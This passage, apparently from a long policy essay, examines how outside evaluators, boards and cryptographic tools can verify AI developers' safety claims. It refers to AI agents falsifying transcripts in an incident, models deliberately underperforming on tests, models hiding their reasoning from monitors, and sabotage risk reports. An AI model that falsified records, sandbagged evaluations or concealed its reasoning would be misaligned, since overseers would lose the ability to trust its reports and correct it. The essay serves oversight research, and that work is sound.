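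Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She said that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI's descriptions of the work appear consistent with her count. They mention that Apollo and Transluce had researchers who could provide context, but the access listed for METR includes only models and records. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it hasn't yet approved for contact.

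Apollo can publish information from employees, even from an approved conversation, only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor stopped working for two weeks. If Apollo found the gap in the monitoring records, it could report it, subject to redaction, without relying on the engineer. If it had no access to those records, or none existed, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to what the engineer said. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could tell readers about the refusal.

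This is a reasonable way to keep rumours out of a report. Engineers misremember things and sometimes talk confidently about systems they don't work on. The rule can also protect the engineer, because a finding based on records doesn't identify who first mentioned the problem. It works much less well for facts that nobody wrote down, such as which alerts staff routinely dismiss. Apollo might hear the same story from five engineers and still need the company's permission to publish it.

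A refusal would then give readers a little information, but they should be wary of treating it as a confession. OpenAI might refuse because the engineer was right, because it couldn't confirm the story, or because its lawyers didn't want it to sign anything while California was suing it. A refusal would mean little if OpenAI refused nearly every request, so Apollo could report how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI provided.

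### Redactions

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Anthropic can require METR to redact information only in narrow categories Anthropic set in advance. METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

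Both sets of terms clearly improve on the summer monitoring pilot, which gave the evaluators no such rights. METR's right to object in public is especially useful because it makes excessive redaction embarrassing for Anthropic. But when Apollo or METR bases a conclusion on evidence it can't show, readers still have to decide how much to trust the evaluator.

Transluce has a stricter limit, since it can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI may want to keep rivals from learning what it is about to release. But the limit could also keep the public from learning about a problem for as long as OpenAI kept the model in-house. The Hugging Face incident showed that a model can do damage without being on sale.

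### Retaliation

A developer that dislikes a report doesn't have to punish the evaluator openly. It can decide not to invite them back.

Short pilots are a weak basis for independence when the company decides whether the evaluator gets more access afterwards. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027, with broader access and lasting about eight weeks. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR review its monitors more broadly once they settle the scope. Both evaluators could lose these opportunities if their first findings annoy OpenAI. SecureBio is in a similar position at Anthropic, which says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after its current review.

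Neither company has said these decisions will depend on how favourable the reports are, and companies have good reason to see how a pilot goes before extending it. But a developer could remove much of the pressure by committing to the next assessment before seeing the results of the first.

Employees who help evaluators need protection too. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information during an outside safety collaboration. TheZvi warns that the dismissals, whether or not they were justified, could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators.

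### How far the agreements meet the pledge

"Employee-like access" is open to interpretation, because employees don't see everything either. A company may well keep customer data and model architecture from most of its staff. If the term allows for such limits, METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes fairly close to the promise. The six METR researchers have offices, company laptops and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

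Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people could not audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Krell has a point, since six people can miss a great deal, but a small team that can choose where to look may find things that a much larger team with fixed questions would not.

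OpenAI's November agreements are much further from what Altman promised. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. His former colleague Mikita Balesni said that in the week he left, he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and had asked why this was necessary, given Altman's public commitment. Both men have reason to be angry with OpenAI, but Korbak also knew how such access worked, because he was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Readers can also check their criticism against the published terms, which limit evaluators to approved contacts and fixed questions and give them no access to Slack.

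OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurances work, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen these relationships. Anthropic had given METR broader access a month earlier, despite the lack of standards.

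OpenAI announced less than Altman had promised. It offered evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as ITPro quotes it, and said the work supported its commitments under the White House Accord. TheZvi thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord and welcomes them as a start, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

The second Transluce assessment should give some indication of whether OpenAI intends to go further. Under the current plan, Transluce would receive information about how test results affect model release decisions. It could then begin to examine how OpenAI responds to bad results, as well as the quality of the tests.

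## Showing secrets to a few executives or scientists

A developer that doesn't want evaluators working inside the company can show its evidence to a few people and ask everyone else to trust their conclusions. This exposes fewer secrets than embedding evaluators would, because they may need only some documents and answers to their questions. But everyone else learns only those conclusions, and has to judge whether the people who reached them were competent, saw enough and would have reported a bad result.

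Showing secrets to a chosen reader takes four steps. First, someone, usually the developer, chooses the reader. The developer then hands over the evidence, and the reader tries to find out whether anything is missing. A contract or company rule determines what the reader may say afterwards, which can range from one word to many pages of criticism. Finally, other people need a reason to believe the reader's verdict, such as a penalty for lying or the reader's lack of a stake in the answer. Each step works differently depending on whether the reader is an executive, a director or an independent scientist.

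### The company vouches for itself

In the simplest version, the company or one of its officers makes an attestation, a formal statement vouching for a fact that others can't check. Nobody outside the company sees the evidence.

OpenAI shared secrets with METR when METR evaluated GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. METR could measure the model's performance, but a low score would have meant little if OpenAI had trained the model to hide a skill. METR therefore asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. The public could not judge the answers as easily because, according to Lucas Sato of METR, the published evaluation left out some details of the checklist and its specific language. Sato added that no redaction had affected the conclusions.

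METR published the wording of a similar checklist that October, in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It had asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently weaken abilities relevant to its risk thresholds;
- the model had no surprising features that METR had not heard about, such as a scratchpad shared between many copies;
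- training had not directly penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning;
- nobody had observed the model deliberately doing badly on tests;
- METR's access was good enough to draw out roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen.

METR could not publish Anthropic's answers either. Still, such a checklist is better than a general assurance of safety, because a specific statement is harder to explain away if it proves false, and someone at the company has to look up the answer. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer may well have been an honest mistake, but it could have gone uncorrected if METR had written it down without asking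 for details.

METR also tried to check the answers with Anthropic's staff. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, and Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact people privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one employee and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The method is promising, but a single interview barely tested the answers. If one relevant employee in ten knew that an answer was false and would say so, one interview would have a 10% chance of exposing it, and ten interviews about 65%.

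METR's progress report attributes the GPT-5 answers to OpenAI, not to a named officer. A chief scientist who signed such answers would risk their reputation if the answers proved false. Under America's Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies must certify their companies' financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. No comparable penalty applies specifically to a safety checklist. A chief scientist also reports to the chief executive, probably owns shares in the company, and may know less about a faulty monitor than the engineers who maintain it. The signature would be more credible if the chief scientist first had to collect signed statements from those engineers.

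Despite these weaknesses, OpenAI and METR have kept using the method. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to the main claims in an earlier questionnaire.

### Telling the board

Unlike an evaluator, a company's directors can demand to see its secrets and can dismiss its chief executive. But OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 showed that these powers may achieve little when directors can't explain their decision to others.

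The nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI then had six members: Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three independent directors. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request. In it, he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the directors' discussions.

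The memo relied heavily on screenshots from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever testified that he had not checked some of its claims with the people they were about, and that he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters.

On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but published no evidence. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

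The directors' secrecy hurt them because it kept the memo from people who could have corrected or confirmed it, and left the board with no reasons to show the staff for its decision. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation they couldn't read. Many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt, so better evidence might not have changed their minds.

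A new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's summary of the review, published in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety or security. The firm also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and that the old board had acted without conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. OpenAI kept the full report private, so the public again had to rely on conclusions without seeing the evidence for them.

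The memo was about a manager's honesty rather than the safety of a particular model, but that honesty matters for safety claims because directors learn about models mostly from managers. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in a 2024 podcast that Altman had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's new chair responded by pointing to the review's conclusions. If Toner was right, the old board could not have vouched for those processes, no matter how much authority it had.

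Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. It requires the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy to approve each report, then share it, along with internal criticism, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect directors.

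The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on a comparison with other developers. This would happen if Anthropic admitted that AI posed a high risk but argued that its own models added relatively little. Directors would have good reason to examine that argument closely, because any developer in a race could make it.

Anthropic also promises to show the final, unredacted report to at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. This may catch more false statements than informing the directors, because someone who works on a monitor can recognise a false statement about it. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one possible recipient is an executive outside the responsible officer's chain of command. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the Risk Reports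 as relying largely on self-reporting. The 200 employees can object to a report, but the public won't necessarily hear about their objections.

### An independent scientist reads the evidence

METR's checklist for Anthropic was part of a broader experiment in which the company asked METR to read its full argument about sabotage risk and comment on it in public. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

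On 20 August 2025 a small team at METR received the draft, including the passages Anthropic planned to redact. The team also read an unredacted internal review, sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. They could question staff in a shared Slack channel.

Anthropic wanted to redact some details of how it filtered training data, trained its models and changed them between generations, and the status of some internal research. METR confirmed that the public version marked every redaction, and agreed that the missing details would plausibly help competitors. It considered the redactions reasonable on balance.

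Only a few of the redactions mattered to METR's own assessment. They concerned how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended summarising this material. Anthropic then added to the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. METR could not directly verify the estimate, so members of the public who relied on METR were also relying on Anthropic on this point.

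METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the argument. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might pursue a bad goal almost by instinct, without writing the goal down, especially if training had discouraged it from doing so. METR's public review disclosed that, according to Anthropic's confidential answers, such training had happened to a limited extent. A trusted reader can sometimes share the important part of a secret in this way without the details a rival would want.

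METR's published review listed three significant and nine minor issues. An earlier version had listed six significant and 17 minor ones. Anthropic fixed many of these, and METR added some new ones. Anthropic had the right to review the text before publication, but METR said that the company made no changes and that the process did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. A developer determined to deceive METR might still have succeeded, because so much of the evidence came from the developer's own answers.

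METR continued this work in March 2026, when it reviewed two versions of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). In May, while reviewing Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR relied partly on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A reviewer allowed to say only "safe" or "unsafe" would have had to approve the claim without revealing that Anthropic's argument for it was weak.

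### What Anthropic now promises

Anthropic's current policy turns the 2025 experiment into a commitment, but requires an external review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of progress. A model could therefore help people make biological weapons without triggering a compulsory review.

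The Long-Term Benefit Trust can fill this gap. Since April 2026, when Anthropic adopted version 3.2 of the policy, the trust has been able to request a review of any Risk Report. But Anthropic still proposes the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval, and the review may be private.

The terms for a compulsory review are fairly strong. Anthropic can withhold a passage from the reviewer only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the passage is sensitive or might leak. The reviewer has to assess the redactions as well as the argument, and can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review. The reviewing organisation and the people doing the review can't have a financial stake in Anthropic. Those people also can't be related to Anthropic's staff, live with them or be in a relationship with them.

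The timing is weaker, because Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board and trust consider the report. Until it does, a reviewer could find a serious error after the company has acted on the report. Anthropic can also change the policy if the board approves after consulting the trust, and it had published nine versions by July 2026.

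OpenAI's usual terms for outside assessors in November 2025 gave them less freedom. The contract excerpts it published required assessors to get approval before publishing and to keep the outputs of unreleased models, their own work and the contract's terms confidential. In one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ended after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then a developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

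### Lawyers, merger teams and Huawei's code

Other industries have shown secrets to a few trusted readers for decades, with mixed results. In American lawsuits over patents or trade secrets, each side often has to give the other side material it would never show a competitor. A judge can restrict this material to the opposing side's outside lawyers and approved experts, who may not pass it on to their own client. The federal court for northern California has a model order for source code, which requires the code to stay on a secured computer in a secured room, with no internet connection. Readers can't copy the code onto their own devices, but they can ask for printouts of limited portions.

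The experts who read secret code in a lawsuit work for the owner's opponent, so people have good reason to believe them if they concede that the code is clean. AI developers usually choose their own readers. They could come closer to the courtroom model by letting critics nominate a scientist, while keeping the right to object to one with a genuine conflict of interest.

Such orders can still fail when lawyers are careless. In a patent case between Apple and Samsung, Samsung's outside lawyers failed to black out all the terms of Apple's confidential licence with Nokia in an expert report, then made the report available to dozens of Samsung employees. A judge ordered the law firm to pay about $2 million of Apple's and Nokia's legal costs. The penalty may have deterred other firms, but it could not undo the disclosure.

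Companies planning to merge face a similar problem, because competition law treats them as rivals until the deal closes. They often appoint a "clean team" of outside advisers, or employees with no role in sales or pricing, to study both companies' prices and customers. The team gives the executives only totals and conclusions. If the deal collapses, employees on the team may have to avoid competing work for a while.

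It is hard to measure how well clean teams keep secrets because the public doesn't see the successes, though failures to use proper safeguards are more visible. In 2018 the European Commission fined the telecoms company Altice €124.5 million for taking control of PT Portugal too early, and found that Altice had received sensitive commercial information without any confidentiality agreement. A clean team has an easier job than someone reviewing an AI developer's safety evidence. The buyer will lose its own money if the team's figures are wrong, so it has a strong reason to want an accurate answer. A developer whose system is wrongly judged safe may profit while other people bear the risk.

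Britain's centre for examining Huawei equipment is the closest of the three to AI evaluation. British telephone networks used equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company, and the government worried about flaws or hidden access in its code. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where staff with British security clearance could examine the code. Huawei owned and funded the centre, and in 2013 a parliamentary committee criticised this as a form of self-policing. The government responded by setting up an oversight board, led by a senior intelligence official, that published annual reports.

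The centre was willing to criticise its owner, Huawei. In 2019 the oversight board reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering, and said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks. British officials did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects. Readers had reason to trust the finding of defects because it embarrassed Huawei, and the finding about the Chinese state because it was inconvenient for people who wanted to ban the company.

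But the staff could not reliably show that the code they had read was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software did not produce consistent results. AI evaluators can have the same problem, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it couldn't verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards. A trusted reader needs a way to confirm that the evidence applies to the system people are using.

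In July 2020 the government banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment and ordered existing equipment to be removed by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was that American sanctions would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers, which would make its products harder to assess. The centre's ten years of inspections had produced believable findings, but these could not reassure people about equipment it had not yet seen.

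### How much trust a verdict loses

In the earlier example, a clean report raised belief in a claim from 60% to 83%. The reader who wrote it approved 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Now suppose the public also doubts the reader's honesty, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the reader is candid and a 20% chance that the reader would approve anything.

A true claim now gets approval 96% of the time (80% of 95%, plus 20%), and a false one 44% of the time (80% of 30%, plus 20%). Out of 100 claims, of which 60 are true, the public would hear approvals of roughly 58 true claims and 18 false ones. The public would therefore be about 77% confident that an approved claim is true.

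| Chance that the reader is candid | Belief after an approval | Belief after a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 10% |
| 80% | 77% | 10% |
| 50% | 69% | 10% |
| 20% | 63% | 10% |

If the public thinks a reader has only a 20% chance of being candid, that reader's approval adds no more trust than the company's own claim did. A rejection is equally convincing in every row, because a reader who approves everything would never issue one. This helps explain why people believed a centre that Huawei paid for when it reported bad news about Huawei.

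Better evidence can't fully make up for these doubts. Suppose a reader has such good access that they never make a mistake when they are candid. If the public sees a 20% chance that the reader would approve anything, an approval can raise belief only to 88%. Beyond some point, a developer would gain more by letting someone else choose the reader than by showing the reader more files.

### What a trusted reader can't do

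Because people can't forget a secret on purpose, the northern California model order bars those who have seen an opponent's technical secrets from helping to draft patents in the same field for up to two years after the case ends. A similar ban on working for rival AI developers would be expensive for a mid-career scientist, so the developer or a common fund might have to provide compensation. Retired scientists and academics would need less compensation, but they may know less about how frontier models work now. Scientists at rival companies know the most, but they could also most easily use what they learn.

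Capture is harder to prevent with a ban, because it can happen without a bribe or a job offer. A reader who enjoys being one of the few people with access may start to give the company the benefit of the doubt. Anthropic recognises part of this problem in its policy, which says that reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. That condition could be difficult to meet, since METR and its competitors mainly review frontier developers.

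Even an honest reader may make mistakes. Secrecy also limited who could check METR's work in 2025 at first, though the team could later share information with METR's other core staff. A second reader would help, but how much depends on who chooses the readers. If the two make unrelated errors and the public's doubts about each are also unrelated, two approvals would raise belief from 60% to about 88%. If the same company picked both for the same reasons, so that either both would be candid or both would approve anything, two approvals would raise belief only to about 84%.

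People who are shown a developer's secrets can't reveal all the reasons for their conclusions, a problem the OpenAI board faced in 2023. They can still publish the assumptions they relied on, as METR did with its checklist, and say whether the missing evidence mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit should also state the conditions under which its findings hold, and that the findings should lapse automatically when those conditions change. Readers could then tell whether a verdict still applied after the developer updated the model.

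### Too few people in the know

Some people object to leaving the most important decisions to any small group, however honest and expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, raised this objection in April 2025 in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defined AGI as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He expected the company that built one to keep it secret for months while using it to develop even more powerful systems.

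Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for working out whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected officials would decide which concerns to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought this group would probably conclude that the system shared their goals when it did not, because they would be in a hurry and would have reasons to believe that they had not taken huge risks. Some failures might lead the system to hide the problem. If the system did obey them, a tiny group would hold unprecedented power over everyone else.

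He had favoured secrecy because he feared that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind after concluding that they would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that foreign spies would find out what the public didn't know. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, stayed hidden from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo wanted the public to know what the latest systems could do and to see a written case for their safety, which employees would be free to criticise in public. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models the company was using internally, but the weights would stay secret. He estimated that such measures would bring ten to a thousand times as much brainpower to checking the company's reasoning, though he said he was not confident in his specific recommendations.

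Some readers replied that this would help competitors much more than he allowed. Rivals could use results and descriptions of how a company uses its models to choose the right research and raise money. Others answered that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is happening, so secrecy mainly keeps the public uninformed. They disagreed mostly about how much disclosure would speed up competitors, which neither side measured. Critics also worried about misuse, since safety researchers often need models that don't refuse dangerous requests. Ten thousand researchers are easier to monitor than the whole public, but even one of them could do serious damage with such a model.

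A commenter on the essay doubted that openness would spread power, arguing that whoever chooses the goals of the most powerful system, whether the developer or the president, will have the power even if the public is told. This seems too pessimistic about the period before such a system exists, when courts, legislators and employees can still stop a company if they know what it is doing. Still, people could read a safety case in full and have no say in the decision.

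Showing the secret evidence to an independent scientist answers only part of Kokotajlo's objection. The scientist might notice that the company's leaders had fooled themselves about a monitor, and adding a few more readers would make that more likely. But some of the decisions Kokotajlo describes are not mainly technical, such as whether an AI system should obey the company or the government if they disagree. A scientist who has seen all the evidence is no better qualified than anyone else to make that choice for the public.

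## Checking a claim by computation without revealing the secret

A trusted reader can make a mistake, grow too friendly with the company or take a job at a rival. Computation can take over part of that reader's work by showing outsiders that a result is genuine without revealing the material behind it.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect. Their test questions can end up in training data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) adds that questions about cyberattacks can be dangerous in themselves. A developer that knows how an evaluator will score the answers can also raise the score without improving the model. The paper compares this to Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected regulators' emissions tests from the steering wheel's position, the speed and the air pressure. An AI developer wouldn't need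 such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system being tested.

Outside checks of an AI model can create what has been called a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something the other wants to hide. The evaluator may need the model's weights or training details. The developer needs to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, but watching the evaluator work could reveal the test to the developer.

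In practice, the developer's secrets usually get more protection than the evaluator's. Most evaluators send their questions to a model on the developer's servers, where the developer could read them. OpenAI says it gave GPT-5's testers "zero-data retention where needed", but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators can verify such policies. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, therefore keep their fully private questions away from commercial models and test those models on a "semi-private" set instead.

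### Fixing a document with a commitment

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer commit to a document now and reveal it later, so that others can detect any change made in between. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing even one comma changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

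Suppose a developer finishes a 200-page safety report on 1 March but publishes only half of it.

1. The developer adds a long random number to the full report and computes the fingerprint.
2. It publishes the fingerprint in a dated public log.
3. In October, after an incident, a regulator demands the full report. The developer hands over the report and the random number.
4. The regulator computes the fingerprint again. If it matches the one in the log, the developer has not changed the report since March.

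Without the random number, someone who had guessed the missing text could confirm the guess by computing its fingerprint. The developer can also fingerprint each page separately, then fingerprint the list of fingerprints. This lets it later show page 83 to one person and prove that the page came from the original, without revealing the other 199 pages.

The same method works for records too numerous or sensitive for outsiders to read in full. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the verifier holds only signed fingerprints of a developer's records. It can later require the developer to load a random sample of the records into a secure environment, which releases only what both sides agreed on. If 5% of a large set of alert records showed staff ignoring a serious warning, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of those about 95% of the time. The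 developer couldn't swap in a cleaner record after learning which records the verifier had picked.

A commitment doesn't show that a record is true. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents falsified transcripts, and fingerprinting those transcripts would only have preserved the false version. A developer could also leave out an embarrassing record, refuse to reveal a committed one, or commit to two different reports and later reveal the more flattering one. A public log of every commitment makes double commitments easier to catch, but only a law or contract can force the developer to reveal anything.

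### Running a hidden test on a hidden model

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer and an evaluator can use an enclave to run a test without showing each other their secrets.

1. One side rents a computer with an enclave. This gives it no special power over the enclave except to switch it off.
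2. The enclave computes a fingerprint of the software it is running and signs it with a key that depends on secret numbers built into the chip. Both sides check the signature and confirm that the software is what they agreed to use.
3. The developer sends in its encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in its encrypted questions.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can black out parts, provided that a program confirms that those parts use only approved functions, which cannot send data out.
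5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever they agreed should get it, and shuts down.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that they tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of biology data. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the data and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run. The evaluator could also see the model's architecture, which developers often want to hide.

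A year later, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in an enclave without a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. Processing 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar hardware without an enclave, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave therefore roughly doubled the cost, while doing without a GPU multiplied it by about 22. The model also had to be compressed to fit in the enclave, where it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test. The uncompressed version on the GPU scored 58.9%, though the two setups differed in other ways as well.

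Unlike those two experiments, a Google DeepMind pilot protected a commercial developer's secret model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot on 27 August. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on one Nvidia H100 GPU. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with questions on weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own questions about content harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers.

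*Double Blind Evals*, the pilot's technical report, gives a computing overhead of less than 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia. The report includes no safety scores, so the public learned that the method could work on a commercial model but not how the model had performed.

AVERI also had to trust Google more than the ideal procedure would require. Some of Google's code used proprietary components that would have been too hard to replace, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it. Google's own service signed and verified the report on what software the enclave was running. An enclave is secure only if the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire against its users, and here the cloud company was Google, from which AVERI was hiding its questions. Nothing suggests that Google abused its position, but an evaluator with reason to distrust Google would want someone else to verify the report.

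The largest models would need many GPUs working together, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between the GPUs could leak information about a model's design. Legal agreements and code review are a bigger obstacle for now, according to the 2026 pilot's report. Ten consultants from the security company NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing a different Google system that relies on protected hardware. Evaluators could hardly repeat such a review for every new model, so they would need standard software that someone had already examined.

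Hiding the test's questions and answers also prevents the developer from pointing out grading mistakes. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it could have helped the group that became METR find more worrying behaviour in an early audit if it had known more about the group's approach.

### Proving that a model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. An AI developer first commits cryptographically to its model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them. When the model later answers a prompt, the developer attaches a proof that those weights produced the answer. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that the developer rewrites the model's computation as a huge set of arithmetic statements, then shows that all of them hold.

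Many of these proofs rely on a procedure called sumcheck. As a toy example, take the formula

$$g(x,y)=2x+3y+xy$$

and suppose a developer claims that its four values, with x and y each equal to 0 or 1, add up to 11. The verifier could easily add four numbers, but a real model involves billions, so it uses random challenges instead.

1. The developer adds up the values over y and sends the result, 5x + 3. At x = 0 and x = 1 this gives 3 and 8, and the verifier checks that they add up to 11.
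2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 4, for which 5x + 3 is 23. The developer sends the original formula with x = 4, which is 7y + 8. At y = 0 and y = 1 this gives 8 and 15, which add up to 23.
3. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 5, for which 7y + 8 is 43. It then uses the commitment to confirm that g(4,5) is 43.

A developer that falsely claimed a total of 12 would have to send a wrong line in the first step. Two different lines cross at most once, so the wrong line would almost certainly give a wrong value at the random x. The developer would have to lie again in the next step, and the final check would almost certainly expose the lie. Each round halves the number of terms left to sum, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In a zero-knowledge version, the developer masks its messages so that the verifier learns nothing useful about the weights.

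The think tank IFP once called proofs that keep the secret hidden "egregiously expensive" for AI. Xia and colleagues cite one system that took about 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports that a proof for a model with 32 billion parameters processing 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving the answers to a test of 1,000 such prompts would take about 26 hours and cost $64, which even a small evaluator could afford.

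But Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so the current version is meant for models whose weights are already public. He also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion parameters. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token, and the system can't detect when a developer has cut an answer short.

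Sable also has to replace the model's usual arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic. In one test, the altered model's top choice for the next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. Unless the developer also gave customers the altered version, the proof would be about a slightly different model from the one they use. The longest text in Solberg's measurements had 16,384 tokens, while many transcripts from the Hugging Face incident had millions.

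Proving how a developer trained a model is harder still. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning, a limited form of further training, takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a check that takes less computation and proves that a finished model reaches a stated score on inputs the auditor chooses. But it estimates that computation by adding up measurements of separate operations, and *NanoZK* (2026) labels its figures for larger models as projections. Such estimates are weaker evidence than Solberg's measurements of whole models.

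Zero-knowledge proofs also do little to keep the evaluator's questions secret. The developer runs the model, so it normally sees the questions, and the evaluator can't safely reuse them. An enclave is better for a test that has to stay secret.

### Which safety claims computation can check

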